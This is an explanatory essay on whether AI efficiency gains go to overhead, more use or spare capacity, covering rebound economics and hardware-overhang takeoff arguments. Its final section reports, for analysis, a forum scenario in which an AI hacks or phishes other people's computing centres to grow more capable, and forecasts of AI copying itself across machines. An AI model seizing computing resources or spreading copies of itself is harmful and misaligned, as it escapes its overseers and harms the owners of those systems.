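# Whether efficiency gains in AI are absorbed by overhead or build up as spare capability

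## What it means for an efficiency gain to be absorbed

An efficiency gain in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fall in the computing or money needed to reach the same result. For example, training a program to sort photographs with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). For language models, evidence reviewed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better algorithms alone bring roughly a threefold gain each year, though the gain could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold.

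Even as AI training has become more efficient, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. What happened to those efficiency gains affects how fast AI could improve. Economists call one possibility the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use raises the total amount used. Programmers call another Wirth's law, the saying that software slows down more quickly than hardware speeds up. Some AI forecasters describe the opposite case, an overhang of existing compute, efficiency or skill that could raise AI capability quickly once something releases it.

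### Compute, tokens and agents

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, measured in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours. Developers use it mainly for training and inference. Training makes a model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the model predicts its training examples well. The first stage of training uses the most compute and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues think the largest runs have now passed 10²⁶ operations. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question. Training uses compute once per model, while inference uses it every time the model runs.

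Language models work in tokens, units of text roughly the size of a short word. Providers charge by the token, usually with separate rates for input and output. For most of the past decade, developers improved their models through larger training runs. More recently, they have also let models write out long reasoning before answering, which takes more inference per question.

Agents, which are models that work in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, raise the cost per task further. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and repeats. The software, prompts and checks around the model form the scaffold, which many engineers now call a harness. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five common parts: an instruction to plan,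 a set of tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt to review each step.

The loop uses many tokens because the model usually processes the whole history again at every step. If each step added 1,000 tokens, a 50-step run would build up 50,000 tokens of history, but the model would process about 1.3 million. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use on real programming problems. Their coding agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as chat or single-question reasoning about code, and the cost came mainly from input tokens rather than output tokens.

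### Three sources of gains

Pilz and colleagues model AI performance as p = A(H(i)), where hardware H turns an investment of i dollars into operations, and algorithms A turn those operations into performance p. Either the hardware or the algorithms can improve without the other. AI chips doubled their calculation per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. From 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the operations needed to reach a fixed image-recognition score about every nine months.

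The third source is the software that serves finished models to customers. It groups requests so that a chip handles many at once, stores intermediate results for reuse, and sends work to machines with spare capacity. Google said on its *Q4 earnings call* that changes to the models, efficiency work and better use of machines cut the unit cost of serving Gemini, its main model family, by 78 percent over 2025. The same money then bought about 4.5 times as much service. Google did not say how much of the saving came from serving software and how much from the models.

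Splitting an efficiency gain into factors is always somewhat arbitrary. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, multiplies four factors: the chip, the precision of the numbers it works with, the design of the model, and the surrounding systems software. Lu concedes that these interact strongly. For example, a low-precision number format saves the most on a chip with circuits built for it, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between the format and the chip.

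The size of an efficiency gain also depends on what is being done, so anyone who says that AI has become ten times more efficient has to specify what it does more efficiently. One published estimate of algorithmic progress in language models is 22,000-fold over a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues from its own experiments that the figure could be only 20-fold for small training runs, of about 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would bring.

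### Where a gain can go

In the simplest case, a developer can use an efficiency gain to get the same result with less compute or a better result with the same compute. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic progress both ways. A company that both trains models and serves customers has more options.

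A developer can use the saving to make a more capable model, through larger training runs, more experiments, or a bigger design that costs more per token to run. This is a major use of compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

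It can also do more tasks, or spend more steps on each task, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company's models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and businesses, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. He did not say how many tasks those tokens served, so the rise could have come from more customers or from the same customers running longer agents.

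Efficiency gains can also go toward speed and convenience. A provider that answers quickly has to keep chips ready for requests that may not come, and it can group fewer requests together. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has cut the delay in its search engine by more than 35 percent over five years while adding AI features to the results page, according to its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026).

The company can also lower its prices, or hold them and keep the savings as profit. One gain often goes to several uses at once. Pichai also reported that responses in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, cost less than at any time since launch, even though the company had made them more advanced.

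Last, the machines can stand idle. One company can have spare servers while another is short of them. Google called itself "supply constrained" in July 2026, but The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers of computing time who describe AI startups that committed to more servers than they turned out to need. Startups can rent these servers out, so even this surplus may not stay idle for long.

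### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. A company owns 100 machines, all busy, and completes 100 tasks a day. Better algorithms then cut the compute per task to a tenth, so the same machines could complete 1,000 such tasks a day. A year later the company completes 300 tasks a day. It now runs a second pass over each task to check the first, which doubles the compute per task, and it has moved to a model that needs 1.5 times as much compute. Usage has grown by a factor of 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9, which keeps 90 machines busy and leaves ten idle. Dividing 9 by the busy share, 0.9, gives the full tenfold gain.

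| Use of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain (logarithmic scale) |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks | 3 | 48% |
| Checking each task | 2 | 30% |
| Costlier model | 1.5 | 18% |
| Idle machines | 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 5% |

Each share is the logarithm of the factor divided by the logarithm of 10. The shares add to 101 percent because of rounding. Logarithms are needed because the factors multiply, so plain subtraction gives answers that depend on the order of the steps. If the extra tasks are counted first, they raise the load from 10 machines to 30, an increase of 20, but if they are counted after the checks and the new model, they raise it from 30 to 90, an increase of 60. On the logarithmic scale, their share is 48 percent in either order.

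Real companies also change the number of machines they own, and the accounts have to include this. If the company had doubled its number of machines to 200 over the same year, the four factors would have to multiply to 20. If it had instead sold half its machines, the factors would have to multiply to 5.

### Absorbed or redirectable

Measured by idle machines, the company has absorbed nearly all of its gain, because only ten machines are free. But all 100 machines could still run 1,000 of the original tasks a day if the company dropped the checks and went back to the earlier model, which uses less compute. Dropping the checks alone would cut the load from 90 machines to 45 and leave 55 free. Counting busy machines therefore shows whether other uses have absorbed a gain, but not whether the owner could redirect the machines at short notice.

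Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the two. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines its subject as hardware that "can be diverted" to powerful AI once the software exists, so the hardware may well be in use before then. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, though, found no agreed definition of the term. Hardware can also be fully used without being used well. An entry on computing overhang at LessWrong, an online forum, gives the example of chess programs, which can use any amount of hardware by searching more deeply. The extra depth helps, but a better program might get more from the same machines.

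Some gains are lost for good. Yesterday's chip-hours can't be recovered, whether or not they went into useful work. If the invented company had sold 90 machines and paid the proceeds to its shareholders, it would still have the better algorithm, but it would have to replace the machines before it could make much use of the algorithm. Compute used for training is a mixed case, since the chip-hours can't be recovered but the model remains.

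OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video-making app, announced in March 2026, is an example of redirection. The app was using significant compute, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes the closure as part of an effort to narrow the company's focus and resources during an industry-wide shortage of processing power. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) mentioned growing demand for compute and said the Sora research team would continue simulation work for robotics. This is decent evidence that a company will take machines away from a working product, but weaker evidence about speed or scale, because OpenAI had set no shutdown date at the time of the announcement and neither article gives the number of chips.

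It also matters what the freed machines are used for. Running 1,000 old tasks where 100 ran before increases output but does not always increase ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the output per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough copies of a weak researcher would equal a strong one. Freed machines could still contribute to a stronger model if the developer used them for training or experiments, but only where their chips, memory and connections suit that work.

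### Why overhead is hard to define

Overhead is compute spent around a task that adds little or nothing to the quality of the result. It is hard to know what a step adds. Suppose the second check in the invented company catches a serious error in one task out of twenty. Of 300 checks a day, 15 catch such an error and the rest change nothing, but nobody knows beforehand which checks will matter. The checks occupy 45 machines, so catching each error takes three machine-days. That much compute is worth using for software that controls a power station, but probably not for restaurant suggestions.

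Token counts alone are not enough to distinguish overhead from useful work. In tests for *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 5,600 tokens per run on its own and about 28,100 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same benchmark. The fivefold increase is overhead only if the longer runs did no better.

Agent frameworks sometimes make a model perform worse. *LOCA-bench* (2026) found that Claude-4.5-Opus did worse with Anthropic's own agent framework than without it. The model launched many sub-agents, or helper copies, to collect information about course assignments, but didn't give them the tools they needed. Their useless reports filled up the model's working text, and it had to start again by itself, so the sub-agents' work was wasted.

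The evidence from Bai and colleagues is more ambiguous. They ran each agent four times on every problem and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while in the expensive runs the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. That suggests considerable overhead. But an agent that has taken a wrong turn will both run longer and fail more often, so the high cost may be a result of the failure. In that case, capping the budget would save money on runs that were going to fail anyway, but it wouldn't show that the extra steps were useless in the runs that recovered.

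Cutting apparent waste can also raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which engineers removed 38.4 percent of the tokens that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose 6.8 percent because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it.

### What would count as evidence

To tell whether an efficiency gain has been absorbed, an observer would need the number of tasks, the compute per task, the amount of hardware and the share of it in use, all for the same company and period. Busy machines, rising tokens per task and flat results would suggest that overhead had absorbed the gain. If the machines were busy but completed more tasks or produced better results, the gain would have gone into useful work. Low utilisation or a stream of servers offered for rent would suggest spare capacity. A chip can be in use all day but spend much of that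 time waiting for data, so engineers also track the measure that Lu discusses, the model's useful calculation as a fraction of the chip's rated maximum.

Judging redirectability requires experiments and precedents. If engineers remove a step from a scaffold and success rates hold up on hard tasks as well as easy ones, the compute behind that step is available with almost no loss of quality. If success rates fall, the compute is still available, but using it elsewhere makes the work worse. A company that moved a large part of its compute from customers to training within days would be strong evidence for redirectability. Evidence against it would include long service contracts, chips that run models well but train them badly, and a company that was short of compute for its most important research but still left its chatbots running as before.

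## Economic theory of what happens when computing gets cheaper

The Jevons paradox is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons (1865) called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect better engines and furnaces to make Britain's limited coal last longer, as many people did at the time.

Jevons reasoned that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron then falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Jevons conceded that this might not happen within every industry, but he expected growth in one industry to stimulate others that also burned coal. He left out household fires, about a third of consumption, where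 he thought most of the coal saved would stay saved.

Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. Ironmakers there cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal consumption then rose tenfold, so output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Cheaper fuel alone can't explain that much growth, since railways and a growing population would have raised the demand for iron anyway.

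### Rebound in energy markets

Economists call the share of an expected saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use the rebound effect. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, writes it as R = 1 − actual saving / potential saving. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should use 90, but the owner runs it a little more and it uses 91. This saves 9 kilowatt-hours instead of the expected 10, so the rebound is 10 percent. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

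Rebound works through several channels. Someone who buys an efficient car may drive more because each mile costs less (direct rebound), or spend the money saved on a flight (indirect rebound). If enough people buy such cars, the world price of oil drops and drivers elsewhere burn more of it. Cheaper energy services can also speed up economic growth, which takes more energy. All these effects together make up the economy-wide rebound. Gillingham and colleagues point out that the fall in the oil price can't cause backfire by itself, because the price falls only if people are using less oil. Most claims of backfire therefore depend on the growth channel, which has the least evidence.

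Most measured rebounds are below 100 percent. For petrol and household electricity, Gillingham and colleagues put the direct effect at 5 to 40 percent and do not expect the total to exceed 60 percent in most cases. *How to Explain the Huge Differences in Rebound Estimates* (Schütt, Jacksohn and colleagues, 2025) pooled 1,118 household estimates from 43 studies and found an average of about 41 to 52 percent for direct and indirect effects combined.

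Economy-wide estimates are higher. *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects*, a review of 33 studies, concludes that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. UMass Amherst's *Global Climate Scenarios May Significantly Overestimate the Energy Savings* reports that mean rebound was 58 percent in the 21 studies that simulated whole economies and 71 percent in the other 12. Stern cites two recent studies that estimate rebound at around 100 percent, though he wants more research before accepting them.

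The evidence is weakest for industry, which was Jevons's subject. DESNZ's *Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (2026), a report for the British energy ministry, found only 17 relevant studies. One family of economic models gave rebounds of 1 to 25 percent and another gave 18 to 134 percent, while statistical studies found rebounds of 20 to over 200 percent. The choice of method explained most of the variation. Partial rebound is the usual finding, but nobody can rule out backfire in particular industries.

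Rebound also takes time. *The rebound effect in road transport*, an analysis of 76 studies, found an average direct effect of 12 percent in the short run and 32 percent in the long run. Businesses may likewise need years to reorganise their work around cheap AI, so early measurements could understate the eventual response.

### A formula for compute

Suppose customers buy n tasks at a price p, and n = k × p^(−e), where k is a constant and e is the price elasticity, the percentage rise in purchases for each one percent fall in price. A better algorithm cuts the compute per task by a factor of G. If the provider passes the whole gain on to customers, the price also falls by a factor of G and purchases grow by a factor of G^e. Total compute is the number of tasks multiplied by the compute per task, so it changes by a factor of G^e / G = G^(e−1).

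If customers did not respond at all, compute use would fall to 1/G of its old level, so the potential saving is 1 − 1/G. The actual saving is 1 − G^(e−1). Stern's definition then gives R = (G^e − 1) / (G − 1). For a tenfold gain:

| Price elasticity e | Tasks, as a multiple of the old level | Compute, as a multiple of the old level | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.98 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
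| 1.1 | 12.6 | 1.26 | 129% |

The outcome depends on whether e is above or below 1, and estimates for rented cloud computing fall on both sides. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013 and estimates between about 0.5 and 0.94 from more recent work.

The elasticity is an accurate measure of the rebound only for small gains, though energy economists often treat the two as the same. At e = 0.6, a one percent gain gives a rebound of about 60 percent, but a tenfold gain gives 33 percent. Applying a typical energy estimate to AI, where gains are large, will therefore tend to overstate the rebound.

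The formula also depends on where the gain comes from. If chips get cheaper and algorithms stay the same, each task takes as many operations as before. The total number of operations then changes by a factor of G^e, which is an increase at any positive elasticity, and spending changes by a factor of G^(e−1).

The formula doesn't hold if a provider keeps part of the gain as profit. If e = 1.1 and efficiency rises tenfold, but the provider cuts its price only to a third of the old level, purchases grow 3.3-fold and the compute needed to serve customers falls by two thirds, even though demand is elastic. The price would have to fall about 8.1-fold to keep that compute use unchanged. The provider might spend its extra profit on training, so its total compute use could still rise, but that would be its own decision rather than a response by its customers.

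Busy machines are also poor evidence about elasticity when a provider is short of chips. Suppose the provider passes on as much of the gain as it can, but all its machines are busy and it can't get more for a year. Customers want 26 percent more compute than before, but the provider can't supply it. The price settles at about an eighth of its old level and total compute use stays flat. An observer who assumed that the provider had passed on the full gain would calculate a rebound of exactly 100 percent and wrongly conclude that e = 1. If customers had been queuing before the gain, the machines could stay full even at e = 0.6.

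Elasticity can also change as the price falls. Hull and Sattath give an example in which buyers want 1 + 3(1 − P) units at price P, starting from a price of 1. The elasticity is 3 at first but shrinks as the price drops. If the provider passes on an efficiency gain in full, compute use under this demand curve rises by a third after a 1.5-fold gain, returns to its starting level after a threefold gain, and falls to 37 percent of that level after a tenfold gain. One market can thus show the Jevons paradox early on and a large net saving later. *Energetic and economic aspects of rebound, Part I* (Heun, 2025) provides a framework for such large price falls and for demand that has reached its limit.

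### The DeepSeek debate

In early 2025, two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, V3 and R1, prompted a public debate about these questions. DeepSeek had trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and V3 matched or beat Meta's large model Llama 3 405B. Many commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded by citing the Jevons paradox.

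In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, agreed with Nadella's forecast but criticised his reasoning. Most studies of modern energy markets find that rebound is too small to raise total use, so even the standard example is doubtful. There is no general law that efficiency raises consumption. It often has in water markets, but better fuel economy in cars has tended only to cut costs.

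Epoch AI proposed a different test, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI becomes relatively cheaper. If σ is above one, AI is a "gross substitute" for other goods, and its share of total spending rises as it gets cheaper. If σ is below one, AI is a "gross complement" and its share falls. In the standard model, where σ is constant and AI takes a share s of a fixed budget, the price elasticity is e = σ(1 − s) + s, which exceeds 1 exactly when σ does. The test therefore has the same threshold as the formula above, but it focuses on what AI can replace, especially human labour.

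The essay gives two reasons to expect higher spending. Customers buy more AI services in place of labour and other inputs (the substitution effect), and developers get a better model from any given amount of compute, which makes large training runs more attractive (the performance effect).

The performance effect is uncertain because it depends on how much value better models add. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) adds the same amount of value. A developer then chooses its budget i to maximise k × ln(G × i) − i, where G is algorithmic efficiency and k is a constant that scales value. The best budget is k regardless of G, so after an efficiency gain the developer trains a better model but spends the same amount. If value instead grows with the square root of effective compute, a tenfold efficiency gain makes it worth spending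 ten times as much. Epoch AI's forecast requires something closer to the second case.

Its main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving rapidly. This refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase, because investors had other reasons to put money into AI. Jevons's figures for Scottish iron similarly don't show that efficient furnaces caused all the growth in output.

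### Computing's share of the economy

Ordinary computing provides a longer record. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 devices by how many standard computations each could do per second. One unit is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. Performance has improved since manual computing by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, and the trend changed sharply around the Second World War. Nordhaus also found that the price of computation fell much faster than official statistics showed.

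Over part of that period, spending grew even as prices collapsed. According to Epoch AI, computers were a negligible part of the economy in 1959, but spending on computing infrastructure had reached about 1 percent of GDP by 2000. The share fell after the dot-com crash, and Epoch AI put all computing hardware at about 0.6 percent of GDP when it wrote the essay. Epoch AI suggests that computing changed from a gross substitute to a gross complement as markets filled up. A second mobile phone, for example, is of little use to someone who already has one.

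The share fell even though computing kept getting cheaper. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 and found that costs kept falling quickly, with a slowdown only from the mid-2010s. They argue that the difficulty of reorganising firms around digital technology now holds back productivity, which fits the idea of computing as a complement.

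Both sides of the AI debate can therefore use this history. Computing's share of GDP rose during four decades of falling prices, but was lower over the next two. The peak coincided with the height of a stock-market bubble, so the later decline may look steeper than the underlying change in demand. The amount of computing can also grow greatly while its share of GDP falls. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that computation in data centres grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by about 6 percent. If efficiency had caused all of the growth in computation, the rebound in electricity would be about 107 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because video streaming and social media were spreading in those years anyway.

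The disagreement over AI is mostly about whether demand will level off again. Epoch AI expects that it won't if AI can replace workers in general, because wages make up about 60 percent of American GDP, a hundred times the share it gives for computing hardware. But if AI stalled at the level of chatbots, Epoch AI would expect further efficiency gains to reduce spending. Wiesner and colleagues go further and describe reasoning models' demand for compute as virtually unbounded, because longer reasoning keeps improving the answers. Even if the models can use the extra compute, customers may not keep paying for smaller and smaller improvements.

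### Access and performance

Efficiency gains also change who can build a given model. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual each keep a fixed training budget while efficiency improves. The large investor reaches a new ability first, followed by the company and then the individual, and by then the large investor is well past it. Pilz and colleagues call the followers' gain the access effect and the leader's gain the performance effect. Epoch AI instead uses "performance effect" to mean the added incentive to spend more.

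GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, even as the cost of the most advanced models was rising. Epoch AI cites distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, as a method that mostly widens access. By contrast, Epoch AI expects the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 to help at the largest scales too, so leading developers could use them to move further ahead.

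The performance effect weakens as models approach the highest performance possible on a task. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from training them more efficiently, and followers catch up. A developer can put an entire efficiency gain into a better model and keep every machine busy while performance is far below the ceiling, but near the ceiling it has to find other work for the machines or leave some idle. Total use might still rise, because people who previously couldn't afford to train such a model would start buying compute.

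### What the extra compute buys

None of these models distinguishes useful steps from wasted ones. In the table row where compute use rises by 26 percent, customers buy 12.6 times as many of the old tasks. Compute use would rise by the same amount if they bought the same number of tasks as before but each took 12.6 times as many steps, or ran on a model that used 12.6 times as much compute per step.

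Gillingham and colleagues regard rebound as mostly a benefit, since people who use more of something when it gets cheaper presumably value it. That is reasonable for a driver who pays for each gallon. The assumption is weaker for someone with a flat-rate AI subscription, who sees neither the tokens nor the bill for them, and for a company whose engineers leave an old checking step in place because removing it takes effort. A rebound of 129 percent could therefore be useful work, overhead or both.

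## Arguments that AI could jump suddenly, and what they assume about spare computing power

Economists mostly study what buyers do as computing gets steadily cheaper. Some AI forecasters have worried about a different case, in which computing gets cheaper for decades before anyone works out how to write the software for a human-level AI. The computers to run it would already exist, so AI could quickly go from weak to very powerful.

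### Where the idea came from

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the popular forecast that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060, because computers would soon exceed the processing power of the human brain at a low price and the right software would follow within two decades. Critics usually replied that good hardware does not lead to good software. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, gave them some support by noting that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had improved far less.

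Shulman and Sandberg argued that people who think the software for human-level AI is very hard to write should expect it to come late but to have sudden effects. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving past the point where it is good enough. When the software arrives, its owner can immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version. Sandberg called this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer that anyone can afford. Its owner will have little computing power left for extra copies, and further progress will have to wait for new hardware.

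Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar argument in 2012, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, and called the surplus a "computing overhang". They expected AI systems to copy themselves across the existing machines until the copies outnumbered people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to its widest audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's notes on the book, Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence as optimisation power (the effort people and machines put in) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project could grow by orders of magnitude by buying more machines. Unread text could do the same for an AI that had just learned to read. Bostrom concluded that takeoff, the forecasters' term for going from human-level AI to something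 far more intelligent, would probably take minutes to days or months to years, rather than decades. He also imagines a network "supersaturated with computer power" that lacks a single ingredient and becomes superintelligent when someone adds it.

AI Impacts published its definition of hardware overhang in 2018 and contrasted it with a case in which the software comes first. In that case, the first powerful AI is very expensive, so it stays rare.

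Later forum writers applied "overhang" to other reserves, including compute that builds up during a pause in training and skills that a better scaffold could bring out. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* lists four things that might be holding back superintelligence: data, hardware, software too complicated for people to write, or a missing technical insight. An algorithmic overhang would exist if the insight were the only thing missing.

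### The argument in four premises

These writers differ in emphasis, but the argument for a sudden arrival needs four premises:

1. Enough hardware exists before anyone has the software.
2. A new algorithm can get far more capability out of that hardware than earlier algorithms could.
3. Whoever has the new algorithm can obtain the hardware quickly.
4. No weaker system has already used the hardware to get most of the way.

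If all four hold, capability jumps when the algorithm arrives.

None of the premises requires idle machines. The project Bostrom describes, for example, buys its hardware. The argument can therefore hold even if every chip is in use, though the hardware is then harder to get. A developer who wants busy machines has to outbid the people using them, wait for contracts to end or take machines away from its own products. If the new algorithm earns ten times as much per chip-hour as the work it displaces, the developer can afford to pay several times the going rate. The delay may matter more than the price, because a three-month wait would rule out a takeoff within days that depended on those machines but would hardly affect one that took two years.

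How the machines are being used also matters. If developers have used each efficiency gain to build larger models, the hardware has already contributed to the ability of existing systems. That counts against the premise that no weaker system used the hardware first. It also makes it more likely that the first human-level AI will need nearly all the hardware its developer can afford, which is Shulman and Sandberg's case of a hardware bottleneck. If the gains instead went into serving more customers with the same model, they did much less to improve AI systems' abilities, and a developer could still redirect the machines.

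Overhead could itself be a reserve of computing power, even when every machine is in use. If nine tenths of the tokens an agent uses contribute nothing, anyone who could remove them would get ten times as much work from the same machines. For this reserve to cause a jump, though, someone would have to remove most of the waste at once. Human engineers usually remove it bit by bit, when the bill gets high enough to justify the effort. An AI that was good at rewriting software could do it faster, but a slightly worse AI would probably have removed the easiest waste already.

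### Would a weaker system get there first?

Readers of Bostrom's book raised this objection in 2014. One participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet when it was less intelligent. The participant also found it surprising that a project would use little hardware if hardware was cheap and useful and could partly make up for poor software.

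The objection has held up well for text. Developers trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still bad at arithmetic, so that text did not go unused until AI reached human level. This is weaker evidence about hardware, because the supply of chips keeps growing while the amount of text on the public internet is fairly fixed.

*AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, contains a sharper version of the dispute. A participant had proposed that AI capability would jump once an AI could take over other people's computing centres by hacking or phishing, use them to become more capable, and then attack better-defended targets. An AI slightly too weak for this strategy gets caught early, so almost nobody tries it, while a slightly stronger one might succeed completely.

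The participant argued that ordinary hardware overhang has no such threshold. A little before any AI becomes very capable by using spare hardware, another will use the same hardware to become slightly less capable, perhaps because it has somewhat worse algorithms or less or poorer training data. Capability would then rise in steps, each of which could be small.

Another participant replied that the argument for overhang had always depended on a conceptual insight. If the earlier AI comes before that insight, it can't use the hardware well and so isn't powerful. If it comes after, it is the system that makes the jump.

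The reply is valid, but it makes the argument depend on software rather than hardware, so its defenders now have to explain why one insight would be worth so much. A participant in the 2014 reading group had already made this point, writing that such an answer "simply pushes back the rhetorical buck".

Spare hardware multiplies the gain from a better algorithm. If a new algorithm is J times as effective as the old one on the same machines, and its developer runs it on H times as much hardware, effective compute rises by a factor of J × H. If the old algorithm improved with every machine added, the developer had probably bought nearly all the machines it could afford, so H is close to 1. H can be large if the old algorithm had stopped benefiting from more hardware.

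If H = 1, an insight with J = 10 gives a tenfold gain, or about two years of progress at the threefold yearly rate that Bengio and colleagues give for algorithms. If the old algorithm had levelled off on 1 percent of the available hardware, H = 100 and the gain is a thousandfold, or more than six years of progress at that rate. An overhang can make a software jump much bigger, but the jump is small if J is close to 1 and the old algorithm was already using the hardware well.

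Current language models look more like the H = 1 case. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes AI systems as getting predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. If adding compute brings such predictable gains, a leading developer has little reason to leave affordable hardware unused. A future algorithm could still make much better use of the same chips, but most of the resulting jump would have to come from J.

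Long reasoning gives weaker systems another way to use hardware early. *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* (COT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers) argues that developers can first see a new ability in a smaller model that reasons at great length, instead of meeting many new abilities at once in the next large model. A commenter doubted that this works for the hardest problems, because a person who fails to solve a problem in 20 years, when a more capable person needs a month, will probably not solve it in 40. If so, extra reasoning would make many abilities arrive more gradually, but a few could still appear only with a better model.

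### The case for gradual progress

The 2019 objection is one instance of a general argument in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI first. That AI would already transform the world, bringing nearly as much growth and military power as the better one.

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would still be fast. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, world output now doubles about every 25 years. Christiano expects world output to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. Annual growth would rise from about 3 percent to 19 percent, and only later to 100 percent. The essay notes that British output rose along a smooth exponential curve even through the Industrial Revolution.

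Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first, but denies that they must have nearly as much effect as later ones. Shortly before physicists in Chicago got the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, their pile could almost sustain one, but it produced very little power. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in playing strength.

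In response to the chimpanzee example, Christiano's side argues that evolution did not select for the ability to build cities, whereas companies deliberately look for valuable uses of AI and invest in whatever is nearly good enough. Yudkowsky thinks this is too little reason to expect smooth progress, because the human case shows that a modest change in design can bring a wide range of new abilities. One example can establish that such changes are possible, but it is weak evidence of how often AI developers will come across them.

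High hardware utilisation fits both Christiano's view and Yudkowsky's. Christiano expects weaker AI systems to be so valuable that their owners will buy most of the hardware and use it productively before anything more powerful arrives. On Yudkowsky's view, the hardware may be just as busy, but with work that matters far less than what a better algorithm could do on it. Comparing the results that successive systems get from similar amounts of hardware would give better evidence of which view is right.

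Amodei describes a smooth rise in AI's abilities, which supports Christiano's view. But during that rise, models went from struggling with elementary-school arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems in about three years. A steady trend can still produce a sudden practical change when models become good enough to finish a job they previously always failed.

### Running many copies after training

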